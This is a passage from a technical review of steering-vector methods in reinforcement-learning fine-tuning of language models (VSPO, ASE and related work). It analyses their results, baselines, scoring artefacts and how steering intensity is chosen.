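| Teacher fine-tuning + GRPO | 71.6% / 29.1 | 67.5% / 28.0 | 75.2% / 38.1 | 77.0% / 24.8 |
| SDFT | 61.3% / 33.4 | 59.3% / 20.7 | 76.3% / 40.6 | 76.9% / 23.1 |
| SDPO | 45.2% / 31.2 | 54.8% / 22.5 | 72.9% / 29.2 | 73.8% / 25.4 |
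| Reward-shaped GRPO | 63.5% / 30.6 | 60.1% / 25.8 | 75.2% / 27.0 | 73.7% / 24.3 |
| Text-guided GRPO | 59.2% / 30.5 | 52.9% / 26.1 | 75.3% / 39.8 | 76.4% / 20.1 |
| VSPO | 75.4% / 64.3 | 73.7% / 12.4 | 83.6% / 46.1 | 84.5% / 19.9 |

VSPO has the best style score and accuracy in every column. On MMLU-Pro, its expert score is 19 points higher than that of teacher fine-tuning, the next-best method on style. The trained model's average answer scores fairly close to 70, the minimum for an expert rewrite to count toward the steering vector.

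On MATH, VSPO's lead in style is only 3.0 points for expert answers and, over text-guided GRPO, 0.2 points for elementary ones. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The effect may be weaker partly because the example pairs came from MMLU-Pro, if Zhang and colleagues used the same vector for both benchmarks. VSPO's accuracy on MATH is still more than seven points above every competitor's.

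Some competing methods had disadvantages that have little to do with steering. The GRPO stage after teacher fine-tuning rewards only correct answers, so the style unsurprisingly drifted back. Other researchers designed SDFT and SDPO to improve task performance, and the weak style scores of these methods may partly reflect how Zhang and colleagues adapted them. Teacher fine-tuning used about 200 examples, the same number as the steering vector. This roughly equalises the help from Claude, but it is a very small training set.

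The elementary prompt printed in the paper also appears to contain a mistake. It begins with a request for a solution at "an expert review level" and later refers to "expert-level style guidance", but the guidance describes an explanation for a young beginner. If text-guided GRPO used this prompt as printed, the contradiction may have hurt its results. The prompts also describe every question as a math problem, which suits MATH better than MMLU-Pro and might help explain why text guidance worked so much better on MATH.

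The table leaves out two alternatives that require no further training: asking the original model for an expert answer and adding the vector at test time. This makes it hard to tell how much style control the training itself adds. Asking may not be a strong alternative, since instructions to write in an expert style sometimes made Qwen's text more elementary.

Zhang and colleagues tested a fine-tuning method based on persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. On MMLU-Pro it reached an expert score of 30.7 and an accuracy of 44.8%, barely above the original model. But its designers meant it to prevent unwanted traits from emerging during fine-tuning, so this result is little evidence of how well it does that.

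### How far to trust the style scores

Claude rewrote the examples used to build the steering vector, so its scores might favour the style that the vector produces. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues also had Qwen3-4B score the answers from VSPO and from teacher fine-tuning. VSPO again scored higher in all four settings. For expert answers on MMLU-Pro, Qwen's scores were 73.6 for VSPO and 52.9 for teacher fine-tuning, a gap similar to Claude's. For expert answers on MATH, the gap was 7.9 points in Qwen's scores and 3.0 in Claude's.

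This makes it less likely that the result depends on using Claude as the judge. But the check is limited because Qwen3-4B is also the model that Zhang and colleagues trained, and it didn't score the text-guided answers that nearly tied with VSPO. The paper reports no human ratings. Qwen also scored VSPO's answers 3 to 20 points higher than Claude did, so a score of 64 is meaningful mainly in comparison with other scores from the same judge.

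The paper includes one elementary and one expert answer to the same psychology question, and they look alike. Both define the key terms and then discuss all ten options, although the expert instructions specify a compressed style. The paper doesn't identify which version of the model wrote them, so they may not be typical of the trained model.

### Confidence

In the second style experiment, Zhang and colleagues train the model to sound either confident or cautious. They present the MMLU-Pro results as a chart and describe a trend similar to the one for expertise.

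The cautious instructions require at least one expression of uncertainty even when the question seems straightforward, so a cautious answer isn't necessarily more likely to be wrong. In one sample, the model counts strawberries and apples correctly, then adds that counting is worth double-checking. The experiment tests control over wording. A user who needs reliable confidence estimates would want the model to hedge more often when it is more likely to be wrong.

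### Misleading prompts

In the misleading-context experiment, the prompt suggests a wrong answer. Accuracy measures the desired behaviour directly, so GRPO needs no separate behaviour reward. The original model answered 23.6% of the questions correctly. After VSPO, it answered 64.2% correctly, the highest accuracy in the comparison, and agreed with the suggested answer less often.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage to groups in which GRPO finds no correct answer. The share of such groups depends on how successes were spread across questions. If every question had a 23.6% chance of success, about 12% of groups of eight would contain no correct answer. If the model always succeeded on 23.6% of the questions and never on the others, 76% would. The paper doesn't report the actual share.

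The training curves give some direct support for the explanation. VSPO's average reward starts higher than ordinary GRPO's, before training has had time to change the model. Unless the steering term itself raised the average, the steered rollouts must have contained more correct answers from the beginning. The curves are less comparable later in training because VSPO's curve plots rewards for steered rollouts, while GRPO's plots rewards for unsteered ones.

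Better resistance to suggestion probably explains only part of the gain. The paper's example question has at least ten options, so the questions probably come from MMLU-Pro, where the original model scored 44.0% without a misleading prompt. If so, complete immunity to the suggestion would have raised accuracy from 23.6% to only about 44%. The remaining 20 points would have to come from something else, such as better reasoning or a clearer answer format. In the example, the original model chose neither the right answer nor the suggested one.

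The experiment also doesn't show whether the model learned to judge suggestions or to always reject them. All the suggested answers appear to be wrong, so always rejecting them would not lower the model's score. A fairer test would include prompts in which the user's suggestion is correct.

### Shorter reasoning

In their experiments on concise reasoning, Zhang and colleagues mainly used two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and took their steering vectors from earlier work. The vectors came from mathematical questions but also worked on MMLU-Pro. There, VSPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an average of 2,345 tokens, about 10% fewer than GRPO with a length penalty, which reached 59.1% with 2,617 tokens. VSPO also had the best trade-off between length and accuracy with Qwen3-4B and a vector built from MMLU-Pro.

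This advantage is much smaller than the one in the expertise experiment. That makes sense if steering helps mainly with rare behaviours, since shorter answers are not rare. The accuracy difference of 1.7 points may also be noise. With 1,000 test questions, for example, the 95% margin of error on an accuracy of 60% would be about 3 points.

### Why accuracy rose so much

VSPO raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 44.0% to 75.4% in 100 steps while also changing the style. The gain is probably this large partly because 44.0% understates what the original model could do. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives Qwen3-4B a score of 58.0% on MMLU-Pro without its extended "thinking" mode and 70.4% with it. VSPO's score is also slightly above the 74.0% that Qwen, the model's developer, reports for a later version built specifically for extended reasoning. However, Qwen's scores and VSPO's may be based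 on different test questions. Zhang and colleagues took their example pairs from a training split of MMLU-Pro and presumably trained on it too, which would have given their model practice with similar questions.

Results from the other methods also suggest that the starting score understated the model's ability. Teacher fine-tuning on about 200 examples raised accuracy from 44.0% to 66.3%. So few examples can hardly teach a model much about the many subjects in MMLU-Pro, but they could teach it to reason in steps, finish within the length limit or state its answer where the scoring program looks for it.

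*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) showed, with models from other projects, that this last possibility can have a large effect. In one example, a model wrote "The correct answer is B" before reinforcement learning and put B in a marked answer box afterwards. A program that reads only the box counts the first answer as wrong and the second as right. Lyu compared four 7-billion-parameter models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, using MMLU, MMLU-Pro and a science benchmark. Scoring programs from public code gave an average gain of 22.5 points. A program that accepted a clearly stated answer in either form found a gain of 4.0 points in the same outputs, so 82% of the original gain came from the format.

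The share depends heavily on the model and the scoring program. It was only 56% for a program that also reads letters in the text, and about 2% for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with another recipe. Lyu didn't test VSPO, and Qwen3-4B had already been trained extensively before Zhang and colleagues used it, so it may have followed format instructions better than the models in Lyu's study. Still, the two studies show a similar pattern. Lyu found almost no format effect in free-form mathematics, where models boxed nearly all their answers before and after training. In Zhang and colleagues' table, the competing methods gained up to 28 points on MMLU-Pro but at most 2 on MATH.

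Comparing VSPO with its best-trained competitor is more informative than comparing it with the original model. In the expert setting on MMLU-Pro, teacher fine-tuning followed by GRPO reached 71.6%, 3.8 points below VSPO. VSPO's gains on MATH, 8.5 points for expert answers and 9.4 for elementary ones, are harder to attribute to format. They are also puzzling because training toward opposite styles improved accuracy by about the same amount. The cause is therefore probably something the two runs share, such as more varied rollouts, rather than the style itself.

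Rescoring the saved outputs with a second program, as Lyu did, would show how much of the gain comes from format, and it would require no new training. Qwen recommends testing its models with a standard answer format and an output limit of 32,768 tokens for most questions. Testing the original model under those conditions would give a more reliable baseline.

### Steered sampling or a different reward?

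VSPO differs from reward-shaped GRPO in both its sampling and its behaviour reward, so the large gap in their results could come from either change or both.

Zhang and colleagues could have separated the effects of steered sampling and the intensity reward by training on steered rollouts with the judge's score as the reward. If this worked as well as VSPO, the steered sampling would be responsible for VSPO's results. If it did much worse, the intensity reward would matter too, perhaps because it avoids noise in the judge's scores. Another useful test would keep the steered rollouts and reward only correct answers. The expertise table also lacks plain GRPO, which would show how much accuracy improves with no attempt to change the style.

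The misleading-context experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of the sampling, because correctness is the desired behaviour for both methods. But VSPO's standard reward includes a bonus for steering intensity, and Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they removed it for this experiment. They also don't report a control with a random vector of the same length, which would show whether the direction matters or whether any disturbance makes the rollouts usefully different.

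The tables have no error bars, and the experimental details omit the number of random seeds and the value of α, the weight on the behaviour reward. The missing α matters most for reward-shaped GRPO, which raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro by almost 20 points but hardly changed style. Expert answers may have been too rare to learn from, or α may have been too low. Results at several values of α would help to distinguish these explanations. The experiments ran at either 4-bit or 16-bit precision depending on the software configuration, and the paper doesn't say which results used which.

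When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on MATH in the ordinary way, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.2 points over three seeds. Seed variation of that size could not plausibly explain VSPO's 38-point change in expert style on MMLU-Pro, but it could explain the 1.7-point accuracy difference in the concise-reasoning test and perhaps much of the 3.8-point lead over teacher fine-tuning with GRPO.

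### Later evidence

As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of VSPO or a direct comparison with it. Three related methods give partial evidence about its components.

ASE changes the sampling but rewards only correct answers. *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* reports that ASE's average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks was 4.9 points higher than GRPO's for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points higher for an 8-billion-parameter one. Steered rollouts can therefore help without a behaviour reward, though ASE also uses several directions and importance weights.

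Chen and colleagues take roughly the reverse approach with SV-Rescue, which samples without steering and uses a vector only for scoring. They build a contrastive vector from correct and wrong answers, then measure how far each wrong rollout's activations point along it. Wrong rollouts that look more like correct ones get a slightly higher advantage, so a group with no correct answer still provides a training signal. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose from 90.8% to 91.0% on grade-school mathematics and from 52.3% to 54.1% on harder problems, but fell from 37.2% to 35.2% on code. The gains are much smaller than VSPO's, although the tasks and starting points differ too much for a direct comparison.

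*ERRV* is the closest parallel to the concise-reasoning experiment. It also steers rollouts during reinforcement learning and removes the vector afterwards, and it reports reasoning about 30% shorter with stable accuracy. Its training objective includes both accuracy and length, so it resembles the missing experiment, which would combine steered rollouts with a reward for the behaviour itself. It therefore supports steered sampling, but only for brevity.

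## Learning several steering directions from the model's own successes

Zeng, Jing and colleagues introduced Activation-Space Exploration (ASE) in October 2026, in *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR*. ASE aims for correct answers and takes its steering vectors from the model's own right and wrong attempts at the same problems. It needs no teacher, unlike VSPO, which starts with a named behaviour and has a stronger model write examples of it.

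If the model's correct attempts differ from its incorrect ones in some consistent way, steering along that difference might produce more correct attempts. There may be several such differences, in which case steering rollouts along different ones should make a group more varied than eight samples from the same distribution.

### The training loop

ASE keeps a small bank of three steering vectors. In the text experiments, each training step covers 64 problems with eight rollouts per problem. Two of the eight rollouts use the first vector, two the second, two the third, and two use none. The loop then runs as follows:

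1. A program checks each final answer and gives it a reward of 1 or 0.
2. Within each group, ASE pairs correct responses with incorrect ones, in equal numbers. A group with three correct answers gives three pairs.
3. The model reads the paired responses again with no vector added, and ASE records one activation from each, at the token a quarter of the way through the response.
4. ASE subtracts the wrong response's activation from the right one's and stores the difference.
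5. Once it has at least 512 pairs, and at least ten steps have passed since the last change, ASE sorts the differences into three clusters. The average of each cluster is a candidate steering vector.
6. ASE matches each candidate to an existing vector, averages the two and rescales the result. These vectors steer the next rollouts.
7. Meanwhile, every step updates the unsteered model with GRPO, using the capped importance weights described earlier.

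At the end of training, the bank is thrown away.

In step 3, the model rereads the responses without steering because activations recorded during generation would contain the steering vectors. If the correct response was generated with the first vector and the wrong one with the second, the difference between their activations would partly reproduce what ASE had just added. Activations from the second reading don't contain the vectors themselves, although the text still shows their influence.

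Clustering matters because differences that point in opposite directions can cancel out when averaged. Suppose right answers differ from wrong ones by (2, 1) on half the problems and by (−2, 1) on the other half. The overall average is (0, 1), which loses the difference in the first number, even though it is the larger one. Two clusters would keep both directions. ASE finds its clusters with K-means, a standard procedure that assigns each point to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats. ASE first compresses each difference to 64 numbers to make the clustering easier.

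Averaging each new vector with its predecessor keeps the bank from changing abruptly. If the old vector is (1, 0) and the new candidate is (0, 1), the average after rescaling to unit length is about (0.71, 0.71), which points halfway between them.

### Accuracy after training

Zeng and colleagues compared ASE with GRPO at the same number of rollouts. All scores come from the unsteered models, and the text scores are averages over eight attempts per problem.

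| Model | Benchmarks | GRPO | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | Six in visual mathematics | 50.26% | 55.67% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Six in text mathematics | 25.47% | 30.34% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Three outside mathematics | 35.54% | 41.25% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Six in text mathematics | 48.96% | 50.83% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Three outside mathematics | 64.60% | 64.63% |

The visual model, which reads images as well as text, also gained 3.15 points on six general visual reasoning benchmarks. The two text models were trained on about 17,400 mathematics problems, so the smaller one's improvement outside mathematics is a transfer effect, which the larger one does not show.

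The gains are uneven across benchmarks. Accuracy on AMC24, a set of competition problems, rose by 9.7 points for the smaller text model and 4.7 for the larger. Since every benchmark counts equally in the average, AMC24 accounts for a third of the smaller model's gain and about 40% of the larger model's.

Plain GRPO is also a fairly weak baseline for the smaller model. Dr. GRPO, the variant that drops the division by the standard deviation, reached 27.73%, so ASE's lead over it is 2.6 points, compared with 4.9 over plain GRPO. When Zeng and colleagues added ASE to Dr. GRPO without retuning it, accuracy rose by 1.3 points. Adding it to GSPO, a variant that works with whole responses instead of tokens, gave 1.5 points. These smaller gains may be closer to what a developer would get, because the main ASE configuration was the one that scored best in the sweeps over its settings. Still, every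 setting in the sweeps beat plain GRPO on mathematics, with scores from 26.27% to 30.31%.

It is hard to say how much of this is luck. The text scores average three evaluations of each trained model, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but doesn't measure how much results would vary between training runs. In the sweep over smoothing, accuracy went from 28.29% to 26.27% to 30.21% as the weight on the old vector rose from 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.5. The dip has no obvious cause, so differences of about two points between single runs may well be noise. Zeng and colleagues also chose each model's checkpoint by its score on MATH500, one of the six benchmarks, but they did this for every method.

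### How much the directions matter

A control experiment with Qwen3-1.7B-Base replaced ASE's learned vectors but kept the rest of the procedure, including the three-vector bank, the smoothing and the division of rollouts. One version used random vectors. Another randomly swapped the "correct" and "incorrect" labels within pairs before clustering. The third reversed the learned vectors, so they pointed from correct answers toward incorrect ones.

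| Vectors | Average accuracy | Share of ASE's gain over GRPO | Solved at least once in eight tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 25.47% | 0% | 42.50% |
| Random | 27.76% | 47% | 45.62% |
| Shuffled labels | 27.56% | 43% | 44.46% |
| Reversed | 27.87% | 49% | 45.15% |
| Learned (ASE) | 30.34% | 100% | 48.85% |

Nearly half of the gain therefore appears without any information about which answers were right. The remaining 2.5 points or so are the evidence that the learned directions matter. That difference is not much larger than the apparent noise between runs, but all three controls fall short of ASE by a similar amount, so it is less likely to be due to chance, unless the ASE run itself scored unusually high by luck.

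Reversed vectors did not do worse than random ones, even though they should push toward mistakes if the learned vectors push toward correct answers. One explanation is that GRPO can also learn from steering that causes mistakes. Rollouts that go wrong get negative advantages and lower the group's average reward, which raises the advantages of the unsteered rollouts in the same group.

Another explanation is that the "reversed" bank is not really the opposite of the learned bank. Zeng and colleagues report that the average pairwise cosine between the three vectors stayed near −0.5, the lowest value possible for three vectors. (The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites.) At that value the vectors lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Reversing all three has the same effect as rotating the set by 60 degrees, so each reversed vector has a cosine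 of +0.5 with two of the original ones.

The −0.5 shows that the directions are well separated, as Zeng and colleagues say, but it is weak evidence that they correspond to three ways of reasoning. Vectors arranged like this add up to zero. Since the clusters were of roughly equal size, the average difference between right and wrong answers was probably also close to zero. K-means would give much the same arrangement for points scattered evenly around zero, with no real clusters.

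The vectors were similar from one update to the next. New candidates had a median cosine similarity of 0.73 with the vectors they replaced, whereas unrelated vectors in such a high-dimensional space would have a cosine similarity near zero. The vectors therefore reflect something stable in the data, but it could just be which tokens the responses contained. ASE records activations at a single token after the first layer, where they still depend heavily on the token itself, so the difference between two responses may mostly reflect that one had a number at that position and the other a word. Clustering can group similar accidental differences together, whereas plain averaging would cancel them out.

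Zeng and colleagues say that they chose the first layer heuristically and lacked the compute to compare layers. A later layer might work better, since Chen and colleagues, who used vectors in supervised fine-tuning, found that the best layers were always in the middle of the network for both model families they tested. The token's position may also matter. In single runs, reading activations a quarter of the way through gave 28.93% on mathematics, compared with 27.89% halfway through and 27.59% at three quarters. Zeng and colleagues suggest that early activations reflect the plan for the solution, before calculations and formatting add details specific to one problem.

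### Why random directions help at all

Random steering may help simply because it makes the rollouts in a group less alike. *Beyond Policy Rollouts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a method from outside the steering literature. It adds one artificial token to the end of the prompt for 4 of every 16 rollouts. The token's embedding is a real token's embedding plus random noise, and it carries no information about correct answers. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 58.9% under GRPO to 61.3%. With the 7-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, but the share of problems solved at least once in eight tries rose from 74.4% to 78.0%.

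But randomness alone does not seem to be enough. Zeng and colleagues also gave each of the eight rollouts its own random vector, with no shared bank and no smoothing. On a single evaluation, accuracy was 26.65%, against 26.00% for GRPO, but the share of problems solved at least once was lower, at 41.59% against 43.91%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the bank and the smoothing contribute to the gains of the other controls. However, this version also seems to steer every rollout, while ASE always leaves two unsteered, and this difference could matter just as much.

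When Chen and colleagues reversed their vector during supervised fine-tuning, accuracy fell about as much as it had with random noise. This is probably because a supervised model has to reproduce a fixed answer while the vector disturbs it, so a bad vector only makes the task harder. In reinforcement learning, the model makes new attempts with the vector applied and the checker scores them afterwards, so a vector that usually fails can still produce an attempt worth reinforcing.

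### Steering the finished model

Zeng and colleagues tested whether adding ASE's vectors while a model answers questions improves its mathematics, which would make training with them unnecessary. They tried 84 combinations of steering intensity, number of directions and token position on each of three versions of Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The table shows the best setting from each search.

| Model | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with steering |
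|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 18.74% | 18.86% |
| After GRPO | 25.47% | 25.81% |
| After ASE | 30.34% | 30.85% |

The effect is at most about half a point, even though picking the best of 84 settings should exaggerate it. ASE's benefit must therefore come almost entirely through training.

Steering can help training even when it leaves average accuracy unchanged. Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time. Then 43% of groups of eight ordinary rollouts will contain no correct answer. Suppose instead that each group has two rollouts from each of ASE's three vectors and two from the unsteered model, and that one vector succeeds 40% of the time while the other two and, in this case, the unsteered model always fail. The average success rate is still 10%, but only 36% of groups contain no correct answer, because the successes are concentrated in two rollouts. A different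 vector might help on another problem.

The effect on any one group is small, but training ran for about 1,100 steps. Over that time, ASE's rollouts for the same problem gave different final answers more often than GRPO's did, and the gap generally grew. Steering directly causes part of this gap, and some of the extra variety is surely among wrong answers.

### Coverage

A better measure of exploration is *coverage*, the share of problems that get at least one correct answer in a fixed number of tries. In a test on 954 problems with eight tries each, ASE raised coverage from 54.09% (516 problems) to 56.50% (539 problems). Whether this net gain of 23 is more than chance depends on how many problems changed in each direction. The gain is clear if 30 problems were newly solved and 7 were no longer solved, but it could easily be noise if those numbers were 150 and 127.

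The smaller model's coverage of the text benchmarks was also higher with ASE (48.85%) than with GRPO (42.50%). The 8-billion-parameter model improved only slightly, from 64.95% with GRPO to 65.48% with ASE, and Dr. GRPO did about as well. Zeng and colleagues also found that ASE stayed ahead of GRPO on both models when they allowed up to 128 tries. This is encouraging, because a method that only made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve would tend to lose its lead as the number of tries grew.

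### How many directions

Three directions did better than one, which fits the geometry described above. If the differences between right and wrong answers nearly cancel when averaged, a single average direction captures little of them.

Using more than three steering directions did not help. In a sweep on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, mathematics accuracy was 29.60% with two directions, 29.64% with three, 27.01% with four, and 28.04% with either five or six. Each problem has only eight rollouts, so adding directions leaves fewer rollouts per direction. The estimates also get worse, because 512 pairs provide about 170 per direction when there are three directions and only 85 when there are six. A larger group of rollouts might support more directions.

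Whether the bank needs frequent updates is less clear. Chen and colleagues compute their correct-minus-wrong vector once, before reinforcement learning starts, to keep the target fixed and save the compute needed to update it. ASE can change its bank every ten steps, but a version that kept 90% of the old vector at each update scored 29.35%, close to the 30.21% of the version that kept half. Without this smoothing, accuracy fell to 26.48%, so stability seems to matter more than using the latest rollouts.

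### The cost of training

ASE writes no more rollouts than GRPO, but it has to add the vectors, read some responses a second time and maintain the bank. Zeng and colleagues measured the extra time on matched runs:

| Change relative to GRPO | 1.7-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Time to generate each token | +2.7% | +2.5% |
| Time to update the model, per token | +15.3% | +13.6% |
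| Tokens processed per second overall | −6.3% | −6.4% |
| Average time per training step | +0.9% | +7.2% |

For the same amount of text, ASE's overhead is roughly 7% on both models. The last row shows almost none on the smaller model because ASE's steps processed about 5% fewer tokens there. Some other ways of helping a model with hard problems add more training time. Le and colleagues report that their hint-based method takes about 1.5 times as long to train as GRPO, and that two competing hint methods take nearly twice as long as GRPO. ASE also adds no overhead when the finished model is used.

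### Problems the model never solves

ASE needs at least one correct and one incorrect response to form a pair, so a problem the model fails on all eight attempts adds nothing to the bank. ASE therefore learns its directions mostly from problems of medium difficulty. With eight responses per problem, a problem the model solves half the time supplies 2.9 pairs on average, about 36 times as many as one it solves 1% of the time.

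If every problem were as hard as the second one, a step with 64 problems would yield about five pairs, and ASE would need around 100 steps to collect the 512 pairs for its first set of vectors. If the model never succeeded, ASE could not learn any vectors.

The limit is less strict for a mixed set of problems, because they all share one bank. A direction learned from problems the model sometimes solves also steers its attempts at problems it has never solved, and may produce a first success there. That success would then create a pair that feeds back into the bank. The coverage results are consistent with this, but they don't show how often it happens. A direct test would count how many of the problems the model never solved before training got their first correct answer from a steered rollout.

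Chen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that a shared direction is useful on problems where every sampled answer is wrong. Their method for ranking wrong answers, SV-Rescue, uses a direction learned from about 500 samples. The gain over plain GRPO was largest for Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest model they trained, which produced the most all-wrong groups. After training on grade-school problems, it solved 32.0% of a harder set with SV-Rescue and 26.6% with plain GRPO. But SV-Rescue also re-ranks wrong answers in mixed groups, so some of the gain may come from those.

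When the model has no successful response to learn from, a hint can be used instead if the problem has a reference solution. Le and colleagues train their vector to imitate the effect of a hint whether or not the responses are correct, so they can use even problems that the model has never solved, with or without the hint. On the training problems, removing the hint lowered the share that Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved at least once in eight tries by 21.3 percentage points, and adding the vector restored 11.1 of those points.

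## How steering intensity affects diversity, accuracy and control

Any method that trains on steered rollouts has to set the steering intensity, which can affect how much of the behaviour the rollouts show, how often they solve the task and how much they differ from one another. These effects don't always change together, so they need to be measured separately. For example, responses could range in style from beginner to expert and still all make the same mistake. ASE's vectors hardly changed a finished model's accuracy, but steering rollouts along them during training produced more varied answers.

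Stronger steering also moves the text further from what the unsteered policy would write. Beyond some point, that policy may learn little from the text, or learn the wrong thing.

### Too weak and too strong

The toy model illustrates the trade-off. In it, each unit of intensity adds 3 to the gap between the two scores. Suppose the unsteered model shows the behaviour 1% of the time and each group has five rollouts, one at each intensity.

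| Intensities in the group | Groups that contain the behaviour | Importance weight of the behaviour at the highest intensity |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 5% | 1 |
| −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15, 0.3 | 6% | 0.41 |
| −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 | 21% | 0.06 |
| −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 84% | 0.01 |

The second row uses VSPO's example intensities, which barely increase how often this behaviour appears. Stronger steering makes it appear much more often, but the importance weight falls, which indicates a growing mismatch with the unsteered policy.

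The toy model has only two possible outcomes, so it leaves out the damage that strong steering does to real text. If strong steering makes the answers wrong, those rollouts can get negative advantages, and training then moves the model away from the steered behaviour.

Weak steering makes the training signal in VSPO noisier. Because of GRPO's rescaling, tied groups get the same advantages whether the highest intensity is 0.3 or 0.03. At 0.03 the five rollouts are nearly interchangeable, so the advantages mostly reinforce chance differences. If the behaviour starts at 50% in the toy model, cutting every intensity to a tenth reduces the average push toward it from 0.75 to 0.08 per group, while the random variation around that average stays at about 1. Training would need about 100 times as many groups to estimate the direction of that push equally well.

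### VSPO's small, symmetric intensities

Zhang and colleagues recommend low intensities because repeated updates can move the model gradually while the vector stays fixed. In the toy model, raising a behaviour from 1% to 50% requires increasing the score gap by 4.6. An intensity of 0.3 adds 0.9 to the gap, so the model would reach 50% after absorbing that shift about five times. Doing it in one step would require an intensity of about 1.5, and the unsteered model would rarely write the resulting text.

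The intensities are symmetric to keep the comparison centred on the current policy, with the unsteered and negatively steered rollouts as reference points. The reward doesn't require this symmetry, because GRPO subtracts the group's average. Intensities of 0, 0.15, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6 would give the same five advantages in a tied group.

With a one-sided set, the unsteered rollout would get an advantage of −1.41 instead of 0, so training would make the model's ordinary writing less likely. The most strongly steered rollout would also be further from the unsteered policy. However, about 14% of groups would contain the 1% behaviour, compared with 6% for the symmetric set, which might justify these drawbacks when the behaviour is very rare.

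VSPO rescales the vector, but this makes intensities only roughly comparable between behaviours, because an intensity of 0.3 doesn't necessarily have 30% of the effect of an intensity of 1. In the toy model, if a behaviour starts at 50%, an intensity of 1 adds 45 percentage points and 0.3 adds 21, nearly half as much. If it starts at 1%, an intensity of 1 adds 16 points and 0.3 adds 1.4, less than a tenth as much.

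The choice of layer also interacts with intensity. Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to choose it. One is the search that weighs style against accuracy, and the other picks the layer whose vector separates the style scores most. These could pick different layers, since the largest change in style may come with more mistakes. They also rescale the vector only after choosing the layer, so if the search used the same intensity everywhere, they could have chosen a layer because its vector was longer rather than because its direction was better. Testing several intensities at each layer would avoid this.

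### Style coverage and the changing effect of a fixed vector

Zhang and colleagues compared the style scores of generated text to see how much variety steering adds. The original model's scores fell within a narrow range. Prompting and rewriting gave either another narrow range or scattered scores that often missed the target. Steered rollouts covered a wider range and reached further in the intended direction, especially for the expert style.

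This supports the claim that steering gives GRPO more distinct styles to compare. However, part of the spread comes from using several intensities, and prompts that asked for several levels of expertise might have widened the range too. The scores measure only style, so they don't show whether the rollouts use different solution methods, which matters more when the aim is to solve harder problems.

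Zhang and colleagues also applied one fixed expert vector to versions of the model saved at different stages of training. The steered responses became steadily more expert with each stage. The researchers describe this as an automatic curriculum, a sequence of training examples that gets more demanding as the model improves. The same vector produces rollouts with a mild version of the style early in training and a stronger version later.

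The rising scores don't by themselves show that the vector's effect grew, because the unsteered model was also becoming more expert. Suppose steering raises the score from 26 to 45 before training and from 64 to 75 afterwards. The steered score has risen by 30 points, even though the vector's contribution has fallen from 19 points to 11. Scoring responses with and without steering from each saved version of the model would separate the vector's effect from the model's own improvement.

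The effect of a fixed vector could grow as a rare behaviour becomes common, then shrink as the behaviour approaches its maximum. In the toy model, an intensity of 0.3 adds 1.4 percentage points to a behaviour that starts at 1%, 18 points at 20% and 21 points at 50%, but only 6 points at 90%.

### How success changes with intensity

Experiments with robot control models show that the best intensity can depend heavily on the task. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its steering directions come from comparing a model's internal vectors before and after reinforcement learning.

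On LIBERO Goal, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the success rate was 82.8% without steering, 88.2% at an intensity of 0.5 and 73.2% at 2.0. If each figure came from 500 attempts, the drop at 2.0 is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The same intensity helped on LIBERO Object, a related set, where success kept improving up to 2.0.

These are not text models, so the numbers can't be used to determine which intensities suit a language model. They also measure only success, and steering could make the movements more or less varied without affecting success.

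The closest equivalent for language models comes from Taimeskhanov and colleagues, who found that strong steering can make individual tokens less likely even as the steered concept becomes more common. Accuracy may therefore peak at a lower steering intensity than style does.

Oh and colleagues also adjusted the intensity as the robot worked. They steered only when a reading of the model's activations differed from the average for successful attempts, using the smallest change that would restore that average. In models already trained with reinforcement learning, this raised success by 2.0 to 4.0 points on all five benchmarks, while random directions of matched length changed it by between −2.6 and +0.5 points. A similar rule might avoid steering a language model when its answer already shows the behaviour, but that would weaken VSPO's reward, which depends on a known intensity for each rollout.

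### Setting intensity by a limit on KL divergence

Developers can also decide how far the output probabilities may move and then calculate the intensity that moves them that far. Poupart and colleagues do this in Policy Gradient Steering with the formula

β = √(2ε / vᵀFv).

Here ε is the permitted KL divergence between the unsteered and steered probabilities. F is the *Fisher matrix*, which describes how sensitive those probabilities are to small changes in the activation, and vᵀFv is the sensitivity along the steering vector. For a small push, the KL divergence is approximately ½β²vᵀFv. Setting this equal to ε and solving for β gives the formula. (Poupart and colleagues write α for the intensity.)

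In the toy model, the sensitivity is p(1 − p) × 3², where p is the probability of the behaviour, so it is 2.25 at p = 0.5. With the KL divergence limited to ε = 0.1, the intensity is √(0.2 / 2.25), or about 0.30, which raises the behaviour from 50% to 71%. The exact KL divergence is then 0.097, just under the limit. Poupart and colleagues happened to measure the same average KL divergence in their grid-navigation task, also with a limit of 0.1.

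The formula works much less well for rare behaviours. At p = 0.01 the sensitivity is 0.089, so the formula gives an intensity of 1.5. This raises the behaviour's probability to 47%, and the exact divergence is 0.59, nearly six times the limit. The formula treats sensitivity as constant, but here it rises steeply as the behaviour becomes more common. Poupart and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation holds only locally, and suggest measuring the actual divergence and reducing the intensity if the divergence exceeds the limit.

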